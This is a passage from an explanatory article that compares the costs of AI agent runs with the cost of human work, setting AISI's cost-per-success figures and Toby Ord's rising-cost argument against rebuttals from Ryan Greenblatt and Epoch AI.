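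Tillman expects the highest ceilings on tasks where a model can easily recognise small steps forward, such as mathematics. The flat HealthBench results are at least consistent with this.

### Are long runs getting too expensive?

With a limit of 50 million tokens, the runs behind AISI's March result cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. But success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each further gain of the same size required doubling the token budget.

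AISI recommends looking at cost per success, the cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. This starts high because very short runs almost never succeed, falls as the token budget grows, then rises again as hopeless runs keep using tokens. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If every run used its whole budget, a success would take 40 million tokens at the smaller budget and 167 million at the larger one. Using four times as many tokens per success can still make sense if the model solves tasks with the larger budget that it never would with the smaller one.

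Toby Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) that such costs are becoming a general problem. He used a chart from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. The chart shows how the 50% time horizon of several models rises with the money spent on each task. Ord divided the cost of a task by the hours a person would need for it to get an "hourly" cost comparable to a wage.

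The chart implies that a human software engineer costs about $120 an hour whatever the length of the task. For the models, the horizon at first grows faster than the cost, so the hourly cost falls. It reaches a minimum, which Ord calls the sweet spot, and then rises as returns diminish. Eventually a 10% increase in cost lengthens the horizon by only 1%, which Ord treats as the saturation point.

Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour at its sweet spot and $13 an hour at the start of its final plateau. OpenAI's o3 rose from $40 an hour to $350, nearly three times the human rate, at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour. Ord concludes that part of the progress in time horizons comes from spending that can't keep growing, and that practical use will fall further and further behind the headline trend.

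Ord calls this moderate evidence. The chart covers only a few models, and some submitted their answers only at the last moment, which distorts the end of their curves. The prices for OpenAI's reasoning models also seem to have been estimates, and Ord suspects they may be several times too high.

Another of Ord's papers, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, gives a reason to expect costs to keep rising. Ord estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Training on that scale soon becomes impractical, so most further gains from reasoning models would have to come from longer answers, which users pay for every time.

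### Larger tasks or more spending per task

Ryan Greenblatt, whose ARC-AGI experiment relied on thousands of attempts per puzzle, distinguishes two reasons why an agent's run might cost more. The agent may be doing a larger task, which would also cost more if a person did it, or it may be spending more per hour of human work it replaces. Only the second makes the agent less competitive, and that kind of increase can't go on for long once the agent costs as much as the person.

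Ord's figures for GPT-5 show how to separate them. The model cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, and $120 an hour on tasks that take two hours:

| Length of task for a person | Cost of one GPT-5 attempt | Cost of a person at $120 an hour | GPT-5's share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | about $10 | $90 | 11% |
| 2 hours | $240 | $240 | 100% |

The second attempt costs about 25 times as much as the first, because the task is 2.7 times as long and the cost per hour of human work is 9.2 times as high (2.7 × 9.2 ≈ 25). Most of the increase therefore comes from the higher hourly cost, which should worry a buyer more than the longer task. The model fails half the time on the tasks in both rows, so someone who could recognise the failures and try again would pay roughly twice these amounts per success.

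That comparison follows one model as it approaches its limit, but a new model could move the limit. If GPT-5's successor did an eight-hour task at the same 11% of a person's cost, an attempt would cost about $106, more than ten times as much as GPT-5's 45-minute task. A person would cost $960, so the agent would be as good a bargain as before. Greenblatt suspected that most of the progress in 2025 was of this sort, though he had no cost data to show it.

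Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects to Ord's argument on other grounds. It accepts that difficult new tasks often need long, expensive runs at first, but points out that the price of a given capability then falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low effort setting needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

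Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the cost of completing a given task with AI falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, GPT-5's $240 attempt at a two-hour task would cost $24 to $48 a year later, or 10–20% of the cost of having a human do it. Smaller models, more concise reasoning and better hardware contribute to the decline. The trend may slow, because very small models may never become good agents. It may also look faster than it is, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

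Epoch AI also doubts the estimate that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times the compute. Ord based it largely on OpenAI's original chart for o1, which has no numbers on its compute axis and only a few data points. Training methods have probably improved since then, which would lower the figure.

Ord and Epoch AI are partly describing different moments, since a new capability can be very expensive when it first appears and cheap two years later. Epoch AI's trend matters more to someone who wants a routine task done, while the initial price matters more to someone who needs the best available performance now, such as a laboratory automating its own research.

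AISI's figures suggest that even the initial price need not be close to a human's. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour, 14 hours of skilled work cost $1,680. A $10 run would cost 0.6% of that, and a $60 run 3.6%. The comparison is rough because the run costs come from the March tests and the 14-hour horizon from July, when the best models may have been more expensive. But even if runs with the newer models averaged $100, ten times the lower figure, they would cost only about 6% as much as the human work. That is hard to reconcile with a general trend towards human cost, though the figures cover only cybersecurity tasks, where agents can check much of their work.

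Settling the dispute would require running successive models on the same tasks at many budgets, and recording what each run cost at the time and what a person would have charged. If each new leading model needs a larger share of the human cost to reach its horizon, Ord is right about the frontier. If the share stays level while the tasks get longer, the rising bills mostly reflect larger tasks, as Greenblatt suspects. Pricing the same tasks again a year later, with the cheapest model that can still do them, would test Epoch AI's rate. The costs should include failed runs and the time people spend checking the results, which could easily exceed $10 for a task that takes a person 14 hours.
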